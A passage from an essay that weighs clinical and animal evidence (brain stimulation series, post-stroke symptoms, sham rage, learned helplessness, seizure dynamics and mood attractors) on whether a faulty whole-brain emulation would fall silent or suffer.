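Apathy, a loss of motivation and interest, is the most common symptom, which gives the silence argument some support. But anxiety is only ten percentage points behind, and it is more than five times as common as euphoria. The percentages add up to far more than 100, so many patients must have several of these symptoms. Someone can be apathetic for most of the day and terrified in the evening. Damage can reduce what a person does and thinks without removing the capacity for fear, so silence and suffering can occur together, although arguments about emulations sometimes treat them as alternatives.

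These percentages mostly measure behaviour, because relatives or carers usually supply the ratings. "Anxiety" means the patient seemed anxious to someone who knew them. Some of the fear is probably a sensible response to confusion. A person who doesn't recognise their own bedroom, or the person undressing them, has good reason to be afraid even if their fear circuits work normally. An emulation with large gaps in its memory, running in a crude virtual room, could have similar reasons to be afraid.

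### Damage that improves a mood or takes the sting out of pain

Brain damage sometimes makes people feel better, or at least less bad. Some people develop mania after a stroke, usually from lesions on the right side of the brain. They may be elated, talkative and full of plans, but mania can also be frightening and make people irritable. It is much rarer after a stroke than depression.

Damage can also cause pain asymbolia, in which people still feel pain but don't mind it. Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda (1988), in *Asymbolia for pain*, described six people who developed it after damage that involved the insula, a fold of cortex hidden beneath the side of the brain. They didn't pull away normally from painful stimuli or react with the usual emotion.

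Yet damage in and around the insula can also cause pain. Garcia-Larrea and colleagues (2010), in *Operculo-insular pain*, described patients with central pain after strokes in the posterior insula and adjacent cortex. Two lesions a short distance apart can evidently leave one person indifferent to pain and another in constant pain. Knowing which region of an emulation was faulty might therefore not be enough to predict even the direction of the effect on valence.

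### How often a current in the cortex does anything

Strokes and dementia remove tissue. The best available evidence on what spurious activity does to a person comes from people with epilepsy whom drugs have not helped. Surgeons implant electrodes in their brains for days or weeks to locate the source of their seizures. While the patient is awake, a neurologist passes a small current through one part of the brain after another, usually for a few seconds each, and asks what the patient notices. The current makes neurons fire for reasons unrelated to the outside world or to anything the brain was doing, as a wrong setting in an emulation might.

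*Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation* (Fox, Baek and colleagues, 2020) reports the effects of stimulating 1,537 sites in the cortex of 67 patients at Stanford. The team excluded any site with epileptic activity. At 573 sites (37.3%), the patient reported a change or the neurologist saw one. At the other 62.7%, neither noticed anything, even when the neurologist raised the current to the maximum safe level. The team calls these sites "silent" because stimulating them had no noticeable effect, but the neurons there were active before the stimulation, and the current presumably made many of them fire.

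The response rate depended heavily on which of seven large networks the site belonged to.

| Network | Main role | Sites tested | Sites with an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somatomotor | Touch and movement | 291 | 54.6% |
| Visual | Sight | 182 | 51.7% |
| Salience | Picking out what matters | 210 | 49.5% |
| Dorsal attention | Directing attention | 71 | 39.4% |
| Frontoparietal | Planning and control | 169 | 32.0% |
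| Limbic | Emotion, smell and memory | 195 | 24.1% |
| Default | Memory and thoughts about oneself | 419 | 20.8% |

The sample contains many more sites in the default network than in any other, but giving each network equal weight raises the average response rate only from 37% to 39%.

In the sensory and motor networks, the effects were frequent and simple. One patient saw "firecrackers" on the right, and others felt tingling or had a finger close by itself. Almost 90% of the effects in the visual network were visual. Stimulating the limbic and default networks produced effects less often, but they were more varied and complex, and included emotions and memories.

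Unresponsive sites received an average of 6.5 milliamps, while responsive sites responded to an average of 4.7, so too little current doesn't explain the difference. Fox and colleagues suggest that the wiring matters more. A neuron in visual cortex responds to something specific, such as an edge in one part of the visual field, and its neighbours respond to similar things. Exciting them together produces a signal that resembles a real one, and later stages amplify it. Neighbouring cells in the higher networks respond to many different combinations of things, so a current that directly affects around 500,000 of them probably produces a jumble with no particular meaning. These networks also have many long connections through which the current's effects can dissipate.

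By the same reasoning, spurious activity in an emulation's early sensory areas could easily produce a flash or a tingle, whereas similar activity in its networks for memory and self-reflection would more often be noise. This supports the silence argument's claim that suffering needs organisation, at least for activity as crude as an electrode's. But a fault that followed the network's own wiring, such as the excitatory loops that destabilised the macaque model, might activate more meaningful combinations of cells than an electrode can.

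Stimulation can also take abilities away. One of the Stanford patients could not repeat a short sentence while the current was on, and another could barely move the fingers of one hand. A negative symptom in an emulation would therefore not prove that anything was missing or inactive.

Patients sometimes report effects when there is no current. The Stanford neurologist pretended to stimulate 116 times, and patients reported a change 11 times (9.5%). Five of those false reports came from one person. This rate is small compared with the response rate in visual cortex, but large compared with the rates at which stimulation produces pain or emotion.

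### Pain and emotion under the electrode

Wilder Penfield, the surgeon who pioneered this kind of mapping in the 1930s, never identified an area of cortex for pain. *Stimulation of the human cortex and the experience of pain* (Mazzola, Isnard and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 4,160 stimulations across all the lobes of the brain in 164 patients. The electrodes reached folds of cortex that Penfield mostly could not. Only 1.4% of the stimulations caused pain, and these were concentrated in the posterior insula and the neighbouring inner part of the parietal operculum, the cortex that covers the insula.

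Stimulating the cortex produces emotions about as rarely as pain. In *Visceral and emotional responses to direct electrical stimulations of the cortex* (2022), Soulier, Mauguière and colleagues reviewed a larger series from 2000 to 2019 in Lyon, where Mazzola and colleagues also worked. They could locate 12,740 stimulations in 203 patients, and 115 of these (0.9%) produced an emotion. The patients reported anxiety 91 times, fear 23 times and sadness once, but never a pleasant emotion.

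Brain stimulation at other hospitals has produced pleasant emotions, though usually not many. *Intracranial stimulation study of lateralization of affect* reports 21 unpleasant emotional responses, including fear and a sense of dying, and 2 euphoric ones. In *The origin of pleasant sensations*, Villard, Dary and colleagues searched specifically for pleasant responses among 10,106 stimulations in 329 patients. They found 13, compared with 111 negative emotional responses.

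A large series from Beijing is the exception. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation*, reviewed about 10,000 electrode contacts in 500 patients. Stimulation elicited happiness at 37 contacts, fear at 35, depression at 7 and anxiety at 6.

| Series | Unpleasant | Pleasant | Unpleasant share |
|---|---|---|---|
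| Soulier and colleagues | 115 | 0 | 100% |
| Villard and colleagues | 111 | 13 | 90% |
| *Intracranial stimulation study of lateralization of affect* | 21 | 2 | 91% |
| Liu and colleagues | 48 | 37 | 56% |

The four together total 295 unpleasant responses and 52 pleasant ones, or 85% unpleasant. This total is crude because the teams used different definitions and electrode placements. The Beijing count also overstates how widespread happiness was, because many of its entries come from stimulating the same region of the same patient at different currents. Five of the 37 happy entries come from one person's left hippocampus. When counted by patient, 21 people had an unpleasant emotion and 9 had a pleasant one, including one person who had both.

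The three largest series agree much more closely on how rare emotion is. Emotions, pleasant or unpleasant, followed 0.9% of the stimulations in Lyon and 1.2% of those that Villard and colleagues reviewed, and occurred at 0.85% of the contacts in Beijing. A single spurious burst of activity at a typical electrode site would most likely cause either nothing noticeable or a simple sensation or movement. It would be very unlikely to cause an emotion, but any emotion it did cause would probably be unpleasant.

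Bodily sensations add to the count of unpleasant effects. The Lyon patients reported abdominal discomfort 152 times, a tight throat 68 times, abdominal pain 31 times and nausea 25 times. Of their stimulations, 4.3% produced a visceral sensation, an emotion or both. Some of these, such as a flush of warmth, needn't be unpleasant, so the unpleasant share was probably lower. The current produced nausea by acting on the brain, so an emulation without a stomach could still feel sick.

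The imbalance may exist because evolution made alarm easier to trigger than pleasure, but it may also reflect the conditions in which patients were studied. The Lyon team had no standard questionnaire and suggests that patients may not have volunteered pleasant feelings. People in hospital waiting for surgery with wires in their brains may also be more inclined to interpret an odd sensation as anxiety. Discover's *Brain Stimulation's Complex Emotional Effects* describes one patient in whom stimulating part of the frontal lobe either had a calming effect or worsened her mood, depending on her state at the time. If the same is true of others, an emulation's reaction to a fault would depend partly on what it was already feeling.

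The effect of stimulation also depends on its location. Soulier and colleagues cite a study of the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain, in which 7.7% of stimulations caused fear or anxiety and 8% caused laughter, some of it without amusement. The amygdalae are a pair of structures involved in fear and other emotions. In Discover's patient, current in the left amygdala felt good, while current in the right one caused "doom and gloom".

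Guillory and Bujarski (2014) reviewed 64 papers in *Exploring Emotions Using Invasive Methods* and concluded that the two hemispheres differ in valence. Individual series only partly fit this conclusion. In the lateralization study, 18 of the 21 unpleasant responses came from the right side, but Villard and colleagues found that the right side was also prominent in pleasant sensations.

Guillory and Bujarski also concluded that emotions depend on networks spread widely through the brain. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, in *Electrical stimulation studies of emotion*, draws on their review to argue that emotions don't each have a dedicated site. Stimulating the same region in different people has different effects, many of them not emotional. Even when current in the amygdala makes someone afraid, the fear may arise in a distant area that the amygdala connects to. Aron (2026), in *Mapping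 emotion with cortical electrical stimulations*, complains that after decades of clinical use the field still has no common framework for interpreting such results. So nobody could yet predict from a map of an emulation's faults which emotions it would have.

### From one electrode to many faults

An emulation would have more than one fault, so even a rate of 1% per stimulation could make an unpleasant emotion likely. Suppose each fault independently had a 1% chance of causing one. With 100 faults, the chance of at least one unpleasant emotion would be 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and with 500 it would be over 99%.

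Actual responses are less evenly spread than this and cluster in certain people or certain parts of the brain. The Lyon patients had an average of 63 stimulations each. If every stimulation had an independent 4.3% chance of producing a visceral or emotional response, about 94% of patients should have had at least one, but only 53% did. The number of faults in an emulation would then matter less than whether any of them fell on a sensitive circuit. In Lyon, stimulation produced a visceral or emotional response at 10% of sites in the amygdala and 14% in the anterior insula, and never in the occipital lobe at the back of the brain.

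The published rates also usually exclude the stimulations that most resemble runaway activity, those that set off an after-discharge, in which neurons keep firing rhythmically after the current stops. Researchers leave these cases out because they want to know what the stimulated spot does by itself. Liu and colleagues found emotional responses at 201 contacts, but only 85 remained after they removed the cases with after-discharges or with an aura, the feeling that precedes some seizures. The other 116, more than half, had therefore come with signs of epileptic activity, and they may be more relevant for predicting the effects of instability in an emulation.

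Stimulation and emulation errors also differ in duration. The Lyon and Beijing teams applied most of their current in bursts of three to five seconds, and the experience normally ended when the current stopped. A wrong synaptic strength would stay wrong for the emulation's whole run. The emulation might adapt to it, as people stop noticing a steady hum, or the resulting activity might gradually spread.

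### Who and what the figures miss

Brain scans often find small patches of dead tissue in older people with no history of stroke. *Silent brain infarcts* (Vermeer, Longstreth and Koudstaal, 2007) reviewed studies of such scans, most of which found at least one patch in about a fifth of participants. Clinical figures come from people who noticed that something was wrong, so they miss many of these lesions and overstate how often a small lesion causes any symptom, including pain. This supports the silence argument's premise that brains absorb small errors.

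Electrical stimulation studies can also miss effects. The Stanford patients were resting without a task when the neurologist applied the current, so a patient who briefly lost the ability to do arithmetic would have had no reason to notice. A researcher on an amygdala study at Emory University also said that participants may have chosen not to mention subtle or fleeting emotions, according to Emory Health Sciences. So the 63% of sites without a noticeable effect probably include some where stimulation caused a small loss and some where it caused a faint feeling.

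The people with the worst damage are the least able to describe it. Bashir and colleagues included only stroke survivors without significant cognitive impairment, and Liu and colleagues excluded patients whose mental or cognitive disorders made their reports unreliable. Someone who has lost language may be in pain that no questionnaire will record, or may feel very little. Other patients die, for example when damage to the brainstem stops their breathing. An emulation doesn't need to breathe and would keep running, so it could enter states that no patient survives and for which there is no clinical evidence.

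Doctors choose electrode sites for clinical reasons, which biases the sample towards areas where seizures tend to start. In the Lyon series, 48% of stimulations were in the temporal lobe, which contains the amygdala and hippocampus, and only 5% were in the occipital lobe. An even spread over the cortex would probably have produced fewer emotions. Few patients have electrodes in deep structures. Two of the Beijing patients felt happy when current reached the left thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, but two cases are far too few to show what faults in the deep brain would usually do.

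These patients also have epilepsy, and years of seizures may have changed how their brains respond. Excluding sites with epileptic activity doesn't remove this problem, because the current's effects spread along connections to other areas.

Most stroke and stimulation patients have a local fault in a brain that otherwise works, while an early emulation might have errors everywhere and no working part. This is the biggest difference between the two cases. In patients, the working part supplies the background activity that release needs, and because of it there is still a person who can be frightened or in pain.

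Delirium is a closer match for that situation. It is sudden confusion that infections, drugs, surgery or organ failure can bring on, and it disturbs attention, memory and perception together. Many delirious patients are agitated, but others become quiet, slow and drowsy, and staff easily overlook them. Breitbart, Gibson and Tremblay (2002), in *The delirium experience*, interviewed 101 cancer patients who had recovered from delirium. Slightly more than half remembered it, and they rated their distress at an average of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. The quiet patients had been just as distressed as the agitated ones.

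## Whether evolved brains settle into distress when they fail

Delirium has many different causes, yet patients often remember it as distressing. This may be because distress is an attractor for failing brains, a state that many kinds of damage lead to and that is hard to leave. The bolder version of the suffering argument holds only if something like this is true.

The silence argument relies on a separate claim, that brains degrade gracefully. This is compatible with a distress attractor, because a brain that tolerates a lot of damage could still settle into distress once the damage became too great. For example, it might absorb its first thousand faults with hardly any change and fall into terror at the next.

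### How brains absorb faults

The simplest protection against faults is redundancy, or having spare copies. If three identical circuits can each do a job, and each independently has a 10% chance of failing, all three fail only 0.1% of the time (0.1³).

Exact copies of a part take a lot of resources, and living things often have parts that differ in structure but can do the same job. Biologists call this degeneracy. For example, someone whose inner ear no longer works can often stay upright by watching their surroundings. *Degeneracy* (2009) cites work by Giulio Tononi and colleagues, who found that highly redundant systems were robust but never had a complex hierarchy, while highly degenerate systems were both robust and complex.

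Brains also spread information over many cells, which is called distributed coding. Suppose that N cells carry the same signal and that each adds independent noise of size σ. The error in their average is

error = σ / √N

With 100 cells, the error is a tenth of a single cell's noise. Losing 20 of them raises the error by only 12%, so a few missed cells or synapses would hardly matter.

Averaging does not remove an error that all the cells share. If one wrong setting shifts every cell's signal by an amount b, the total error becomes √(σ²/N + b²). With 100 cells, a shift of 0.3σ, which would be hard to notice in any single cell, more than triples the error, as much as losing 90 of the cells would. Distributed coding therefore protects an emulation much better from random errors than from systematic ones.

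An unfinished emulation may not inherit all of this protection. Frank (2023), in *Robustness and complexity*, argues that when a biological system corrects its components' errors, natural selection for reliable components weakens, so the components may get worse. A living brain can then work with unreliable synapses because other mechanisms compensate for them. An emulation that copied the synapses but not those mechanisms would have unreliable components and no way to correct their errors.

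### Faults that brains have met before

The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle proposed a general reason why robust systems can also be fragile, which they called highly optimized tolerance. For example, a forester who can build only a few firebreaks might put them where lightning usually strikes. Fires there stay small, but a fire that a camper starts on the other side of the forest can burn half of it.

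According to *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), Carlson and Doyle used simple models to argue that optimizing a system in this way can make it very robust to known failures but highly sensitive to design flaws and unexpected disturbances. The internet, for instance, works well despite changes in traffic but badly when its own software has bugs. An organism may survive large changes in its environment but die if a toxin disables the mechanism that regulates its response.

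Carlson and Doyle's argument suggests asking whether brains have encountered a given error before, although they were not writing about emulations. The answers in the table are inferences.

| Emulation error | Nearest thing in the history of brains | Likely tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| A few missed synapses | Synapses lost through ageing and disease | High |
| A lost region or pathway | Stroke or head injury | Low to moderate, since many injured animals died |
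| All synapses somewhat too strong or too weak | Fever, hunger, hormones, intoxication | Moderate, within the range that those produce |
| Two neurons merged into one | None | Unknown, probably low |
| Excitatory cells treated as inhibitory | None in adults | Unknown, probably low |
| False synchrony from a long time step | None | Unknown, probably low |

Scattered omissions are thus the kind of error most familiar to evolved brains, while many modelling and software errors are new to them. But a familiar problem isn't necessarily a safe one. Mammals have always had fevers, yet a few per cent of young children still have a seizure during one.

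New faults don't always cause a collapse either. The fly model mostly kept working when Shiu and colleagues reversed the sign of all its glutamate, a fault no real fly has ever had. In any case, highly optimized tolerance only implies that an unfamiliar fault may cause a large failure. A coma and a panic are both large failures, so the argument doesn't show whether silence or suffering is more likely.

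### Rage in cats without a cortex

The oldest evidence that failing brains default to distress comes from surgery. In 1925 the American physiologists Walter Cannon and Sydney Britton removed the cerebral cortex from cats, which then went into fits of apparent fury, lashing their tails, clawing and trying to bite. Cannon and Britton called this "sham rage". *Cost-benefit analysis* describes early experiments in which dogs and cats became aggressive after such operations, either spontaneously or during routine handling.

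Cannon's student Philip Bard cut the brain at lower and lower levels to find which part was responsible for the rage, and published the results in 1928. The rage persisted as long as the back of the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain, remained connected to the brainstem. Without that part, the coordinated rage largely disappeared. Electrically stimulating the same area could also make cats and birds aggressive.

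This is a clear case of release, but it depended on the hypothalamus surviving. An error that disabled the hypothalamus along with the cortex would not have produced rage. The largest detailed reconstructions of mammalian brains so far are of pieces of cortex, so an early mammalian emulation might well have a cortex and little beneath it, the opposite of Bard's cats.

Other behaviours besides rage survive the loss of the cortex. *Affect before diagnosis* reports that rats without a cortex play-fight about as vigorously as intact ones. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp asked 16 graduate students to watch a rat without a cortex alongside an ordinary rat for half an hour and say which was which. Twelve got it wrong, generally because the rat without a cortex seemed more engaged and exploratory. These rats had lost their cortex at three days old, which gave their brains time to adapt, whereas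 Cannon's cats raged soon after the operation. The difference in behaviour may therefore come partly from the timing.

Some children are born with hydranencephaly, in which fluid fills most of the space where the cortex should be. The neuroscientist Björn Merker, who spent a week with several of these children and their families, described them in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007). They smiled and laughed at things they appeared to like, and fussed, arched their backs or cried at things they didn't. Their apparent happiness suggests that losing the cortex does not leave a brain in permanent distress.

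Whether the cats felt anything is disputed. According to *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, Cannon believed that the hypothalamus drove the behaviour and the cortex supplied the conscious emotion. On that view, a cat without a cortex was not suffering. *Affect before diagnosis* argues instead that emotion arises below the cortex, which only modulates it. But anyone who counts the cats' rage as suffering for that reason should also count the rats' play and the children's laughter as pleasure. The surgical evidence supports the claim that the lower brain tends to react strongly once the cortex is gone, and those reactions can be positive or negative.

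### A stress response that is always on

Brosschot, Verkuil and Thayer (2018), in *Generalized Unsafety Theory of Stress*, argue that the stress response is on from birth and that the brain holds it back only while it perceives safety. Most other theories treat stress as a reaction that a threat switches on. In their account, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, restrains the amygdala. When signs of safety disappear, the restraint lifts, and heart rate and blood pressure rise at once. They cite Hughlings Jackson for the principle that losing the restraint releases the response. They also argue that evolution favored this default because an animal does better to flee ten times too often than once too rarely.

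If they are right, an emulation could be stressed without any fault in its fear circuits. Damage to the prefrontal cortex could lift the restraint on the stress response. A virtual environment with few signs of safety, such as an empty room with no familiar people, could do the same. Brosschot and colleagues list loneliness, low social status and an unfit body among the conditions that can keep the response going when no threat is present.

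Their evidence mostly concerns how long stress lasts. In one study, worrying affected people's hearts for up to two hours afterwards. In another, people who expected to give a speech early the next morning showed signs of stress while asleep, and dreams and brief awakenings did not account for it. These findings show that stress can outlast its cause, but they are weaker evidence that stress needs no cause, since the sleepers were expecting to give a speech.

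*Polyvagal Theory* disputes that stress is the default. In its account, a safe state supports the body's upkeep until a detected threat disrupts it and releases older defensive circuits. The theory is controversial, but the disagreement matters for emulations. If stress is the default, a lack of information is enough to cause it, and early emulations would lack a lot of information. If the brain must first detect a threat, an emulation in an empty room might be calm.

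Lobotomy offers a rough test of what happens when people lose this restraint. In the 1940s and 1950s, surgeons cut connections to the prefrontal cortex in tens of thousands of psychiatric patients. Many became placid and apathetic, whereas they should have become terrified if those connections were all that kept fear in check. The test is rough because the patients were already ill and the cuts severed pathways both to and from the prefrontal cortex.

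Even a permanent stress response might not be suffering. Brosschot and colleagues say the default response is largely unconscious, and a raised heart rate during sleep is not an unpleasant experience. Their theory makes it plausible that a damaged or isolated emulation would show the physiology of stress if its makers had simulated the circuits involved, but it is much weaker evidence about what the emulation would feel.

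### Passivity as the unlearned response

In the 1960s the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave pairs of dogs identical electric shocks. One dog in each pair could end the shocks for both by pressing a panel, and the other had no control over them. Later, all the dogs could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs that had controlled the earlier shocks learned to jump, but most of the others did not. Seligman and Maier concluded that these dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference, and called the result learned helplessness.

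In 2016 they reversed their theory, arguing that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged adversity and that animals have to detect control to overcome it. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) sets out the evidence, most of which comes from male rats. Each rat receives shocks to the tail. One can end them by turning a wheel, while a second gets the same shocks but has a wheel that does nothing.

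The shocks excite the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem that sends the chemical messenger serotonin to much of the brain. Its serotonin cells then make the animal more fearful and less inclined to escape. In the rat with the working wheel, a circuit that includes the prefrontal cortex detects that turning the wheel ends the shock. The prefrontal cortex then excites inhibitory cells in the raphe, which reduce the serotonin cells' activity.

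Maier's laboratory tested this by interfering with each part:

- When the team silenced the prefrontal cortex of rats with control, the rats still learned to turn the wheel but later behaved as if they had been helpless.
- When the team activated the prefrontal cortex of rats without control, those rats later escaped normally.
- When the team activated the raphe's serotonin cells with a drug and gave no shocks, the rats became fearful and passive anyway.
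- When the team silenced the prefrontal cortex of rats that received no shocks, nothing changed.

The drug experiment is worrying for emulations because overactivity in some 10,000 cells can change how a whole rat responds to danger. A rat's dorsal raphe has about 30,000 neurons, and about 35% of them release serotonin. An error that made the corresponding human cells overactive might change an emulation's response to danger in the same way, even if nothing bad had ever happened to it. But an error that destroyed those cells should have the opposite effect, because rats with a damaged raphe do not develop helplessness.

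Silencing part of the prefrontal cortex had no effect on unshocked rats, which had no stress response for it to restrain. This counts against a general slide into distress. Passivity may be the default response to prolonged pain, but losing some prefrontal function does not by itself make a rat passive. This is only indirect evidence against Brosschot and colleagues, because Maier's team silenced the cortex temporarily and measured later behaviour rather than heart rate. Shocks also raise stress hormones equally whether or not a rat has control, so the circuit for detecting control cannot be the brain's only defence against stress.

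An emulation whose errors caused pain would be in much the same position as the rat with the useless wheel. Baratta and colleagues define control by comparing the chance that an unpleasant event ends if the animal acts with the chance that it ends if the animal does not. If the two are equal for every possible action, the animal has no control. Pain from a wrong synaptic strength would continue whatever the emulation did, so the emulation would have no control over it. If the virtual body also failed to respond properly, the emulation might not be able to control anything else either.

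How long the state lasted would depend on chemistry that present models omit. In rats, the effects wear off after two or three days. Prolonged high serotonin desensitizes certain receptors on the raphe cells that normally restrain the cells' activity, and the receptors take a few days to recover. The integrate-and-fire models described earlier reduce each transmitter to a plus or minus sign and have no such receptors, so a human emulation built that way might be unable to enter the state. An emulation that included the loss of sensitivity but not the recovery might remain in the state indefinitely.

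Chemistry also determines whether control helps. Female rats learn to turn the wheel as quickly as males, but control does not protect them. They appear to learn the response as a habit, which bypasses the circuit that detects control. When the team blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the prefrontal cortex, the females used that circuit and gained the protection. A wrong dopamine setting alone might therefore disable the restraint, even in an emulation with perfect wiring.

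The circuit is well established in rats, but evidence from people is less direct. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* (Tafet and Ortiz Alonso, 2025) links helplessness to higher activity in the raphe and amygdala, lower activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex, and the development of depression.

### Alarms that go off too easily

The remaining argument for a distress default is about costs. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, asks when an animal should flee from a noise that could be a lion. Let C_R be the cost of fleeing, C_D the cost of staying if the lion is real, and p_D the probability that it is real. If fleeing gives complete protection, it costs C_R every time, while staying costs p_D × C_D on average. Fleeing is therefore the better choice whenever

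p_D > C_R / C_D

In Nesse's example, fleeing burns 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so the animal should flee from any noise with more than a 1% chance of being a lion. Nesse concludes that 99% of responses will be false alarms. That is true of noises right at the threshold, but others will be more likely to be a lion. If the noises that made the animal flee ranged evenly from a 1% to a 50% chance of a lion, about 75% of its flights would be unnecessary, even if its brain were working perfectly.

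Missing an opportunity usually does an animal less harm than missing a danger. If searching for food uses 100 calories and finding it provides 1,000, the animal should search only when the chance of success is above 10%. By this reasoning, evolution should have made alarm easier to trigger than hope.

Errors could then produce more false alarms than false pleasures. Suppose the signal in each circuit fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of 1 when nothing is happening. An alarm circuit responds when the signal rises above 2, and a pleasure circuit when it rises above 3. These thresholds are invented. The table shows how often each circuit would respond to the fluctuations alone.

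| Condition | False alarms | False pleasures |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| Fluctuations 50% larger | 9.1% | 2.3% |
| Fluctuations half as large | 0.003% | Practically none |

Errors that add noise make false alarms four times as common. False pleasures become more common too, and the ratio of alarms to pleasures falls from 17:1 to about 4:1. A noisier emulation would have more bad moments overall, though a smaller share of its false signals would be bad. Errors that weaken the signals nearly eliminate both false alarms and false pleasures. A low threshold for alarm could help explain why stimulating the cortex evokes fear more often than joy, but damage can still cause silence.

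Nesse's formula describes a detector that works as evolution shaped it, but a broken detector can be silent, like a smoke detector without a battery. The formula also covers how often alarms start, not whether they stop, so an emulation could have many brief frights without settling into a state of fear. The smoke-detector principle convincingly explains why healthy people have so much unnecessary anxiety and pain. For broken brains, it supports a bias towards distress only in errors that add noise.

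Nesse points out that doctors can often block pain, fever or anxiety safely, because these responses tend to be stronger than the situation requires. The exceptions can be serious, as when suppressing a cough after surgery leads to pneumonia. An emulation with no predators to escape and no lungs to infect would have few such exceptions, so its makers could probably reduce these responses a great deal if they could find the mechanisms that produce them.

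### Seizures and the silence that follows

None of these four lines of evidence describes a state that many different kinds of brain failure reliably lead to. Two other failure states, neither an emotion, do fit that description.

One is the seizure. *Degeneracy in epilepsy* reports that seizures have many different causes but similar dynamics across brain regions and in humans, mice and zebrafish. Researchers have sorted most seizures into 16 types by combining four ways of starting with four ways of stopping. *A taxonomy of seizure dynamotypes* explains that a resting state and a seizing state can both be stable at the same settings, so a random fluctuation can be enough to start a seizure. The same kind of bistability made the macaque model jump to extreme firing rates.

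El Houssaini, Bernard and Jirsa (2020), in *The Epileptor Model*, mapped the possible states of a model that reproduces the course of a seizure with five variables. Two produce fast discharges, two produce slower waves, and a very slow one, z, moves the model into and out of seizures. While z is positive, it follows the equation

dz/dt = r(4(x − x₀) − z)

Here x is one of the fast variables, x₀ is a fixed setting, and r is 0.00035, which makes z change slowly. When x₀ is −2.5, the model behaves normally. At −1.6 it has repeated seizures that end by themselves. At −0.9 it either oscillates without stopping or gets stuck in a steady abnormal state, depending on another setting. An error in x₀ alone can therefore take the model from normal activity to a seizure that never ends. The model describes the shape of seizures rather than the cells that produce them, so modellers can't use it to work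 out how large an error in a real synapse would have the same effect.

The other failure state is spreading depolarization. Neurons normally use energy to keep ion concentrations different inside and outside their membranes. In a spreading depolarization, these differences collapse almost completely in a wave that moves through the tissue, and the neurons it reaches stop firing. *Migraine Aura, Transient Ischemic Attacks, Stroke, and Dying of the Brain* calls a seizure the brain's "minor breakdown" and spreading depolarization its "major breakdown".

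When the blood supply fails, the wave starts within a minute or two and travels at 1 to 9 millimetres a minute, according to *The Critical Role of Spreading Depolarizations in Early Brain Injury*. Electrical, chemical, thermal and mechanical disturbances can also set it off. *Spreading depolarization* describes the wave as an all-or-none response that evolution has conserved from insects to mammals. Healthy tissue can recover, as it does after a migraine aura, but tissue without enough energy may die.

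Seizures also often lead to quiet. *Astrocytes as critical players of the fine balance between inhibition and excitation* reports that abnormally slow or weak activity followed 84% of seizures and occurred in 94% of patients with epilepsy. It suggests that spreading depolarization may be one way the brain ends a seizure.

This evidence suggests that failing brains are more likely to end up in a state of reduced activity than in distress. Such states are not always neutral for the patient, though. People recovering from a seizure can have headaches, tiredness and changes of mood. *Migraine aura, a predictor of near-death experiences in a crowdsourced study* proposes that a migraine aura, which often takes the form of shimmering lines or a blind spot, is how people perceive the silence as it moves across part of their cortex. People can apparently experience silence in one region when the rest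 of the brain is awake.

The tendency towards silence may not carry over to an emulation. Spreading depolarization needs ions, pumps and an energy supply, which a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron lacks, whereas runaway firing needs only cells that excite one another. An emulation made of simple neurons could therefore have runaway firing without the spreading depolarization that might end it, as in Huang and colleagues' fly network, where seizure-like activity never stopped. El Houssaini and colleagues cite death rates of 16% to 39% for people whose seizures last more than an hour despite medication. An emulation would not die this way, and would keep running unless its makers noticed the problem and switched it off.

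### Depression as a state that traps people

Some psychiatrists describe a form of distress as an attractor. *A Dynamical Systems View of Psychiatric Disorders* (Scheffer, Bockting and colleagues, 2024) compares health and depression to forest and savanna, which can both persist in the same climate. Someone in a low mood sees friends less and exercises less, which lowers the mood further. A belief such as "I am worthless" makes the person notice whatever seems to confirm it. Mood changes smoothly with circumstances when these feedbacks are weak, but when they are strong, a small upset can tip a person into a depression that can continue after circumstances improve.

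In this theory, good moods sustain themselves in the same way as distress, so the healthy state is also an attractor and distress is not the default. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that for some people the healthy state is the only attractor. They also acknowledge that nobody can yet measure the forces involved.

*Bistability and Affect Shift Dynamics in the Prediction of Psychological Well-Being* (Goicoechea, Dakos and colleagues) looked for such attractors in daily life. People in Spain and Germany rated how they felt, from very bad to very good, five or six times a day for three to four weeks. If a person's ratings clustered around a value, the paper treated that value as an attractor.

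| Where the ratings clustered | Spain (65 people) | Germany (56 people) |
|---|---|---|
| On both the good and the bad side | 61.5% | 46% |
| Only on the good side | 37% | 46% |
| Only on the bad side | 1.5% | 5% |

Only about 4 of the 121 people had clusters on the bad side alone, although more than a quarter of the Spanish participants had significant symptoms of depression. With a stricter definition of a cluster, the share with clusters on both sides fell to 49.2% in Spain and 38% in Germany. A cluster also doesn't prove there is an attractor, since someone with a horrible job and a happy home would have two clusters just from going back and forth between them.

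A sharper test comes from the mathematics of tipping points, which predicts that a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as its stable state weakens. Before a depression, a person's moods should therefore vary more, and each mood rating should be closer to the previous one. *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology* (Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues, 2024) reviewed attempts to find these signals, most of which missed more changes than they caught. Signals came before only 36% of the declines in one study of young people, and before fewer than half of the recurrences and remissions of depression in others. They also appeared in around a quarter of the people whose symptoms did not change abruptly.

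One of the studies of recurrence, *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal*, followed 37 formerly depressed people who were coming off antidepressants and had rated their moods an average of 524 times. Warning signals preceded 32.9% of recurrences. People who relapsed had more than three times as many significant signals as those who stayed well, which gives the theory some support. Missing signals don't refute the theory, because a sudden shock such as a bereavement could push someone from one stable state to another without warning. But as Helmich and colleagues point out, researchers don't know whether these changes involve tipping points.

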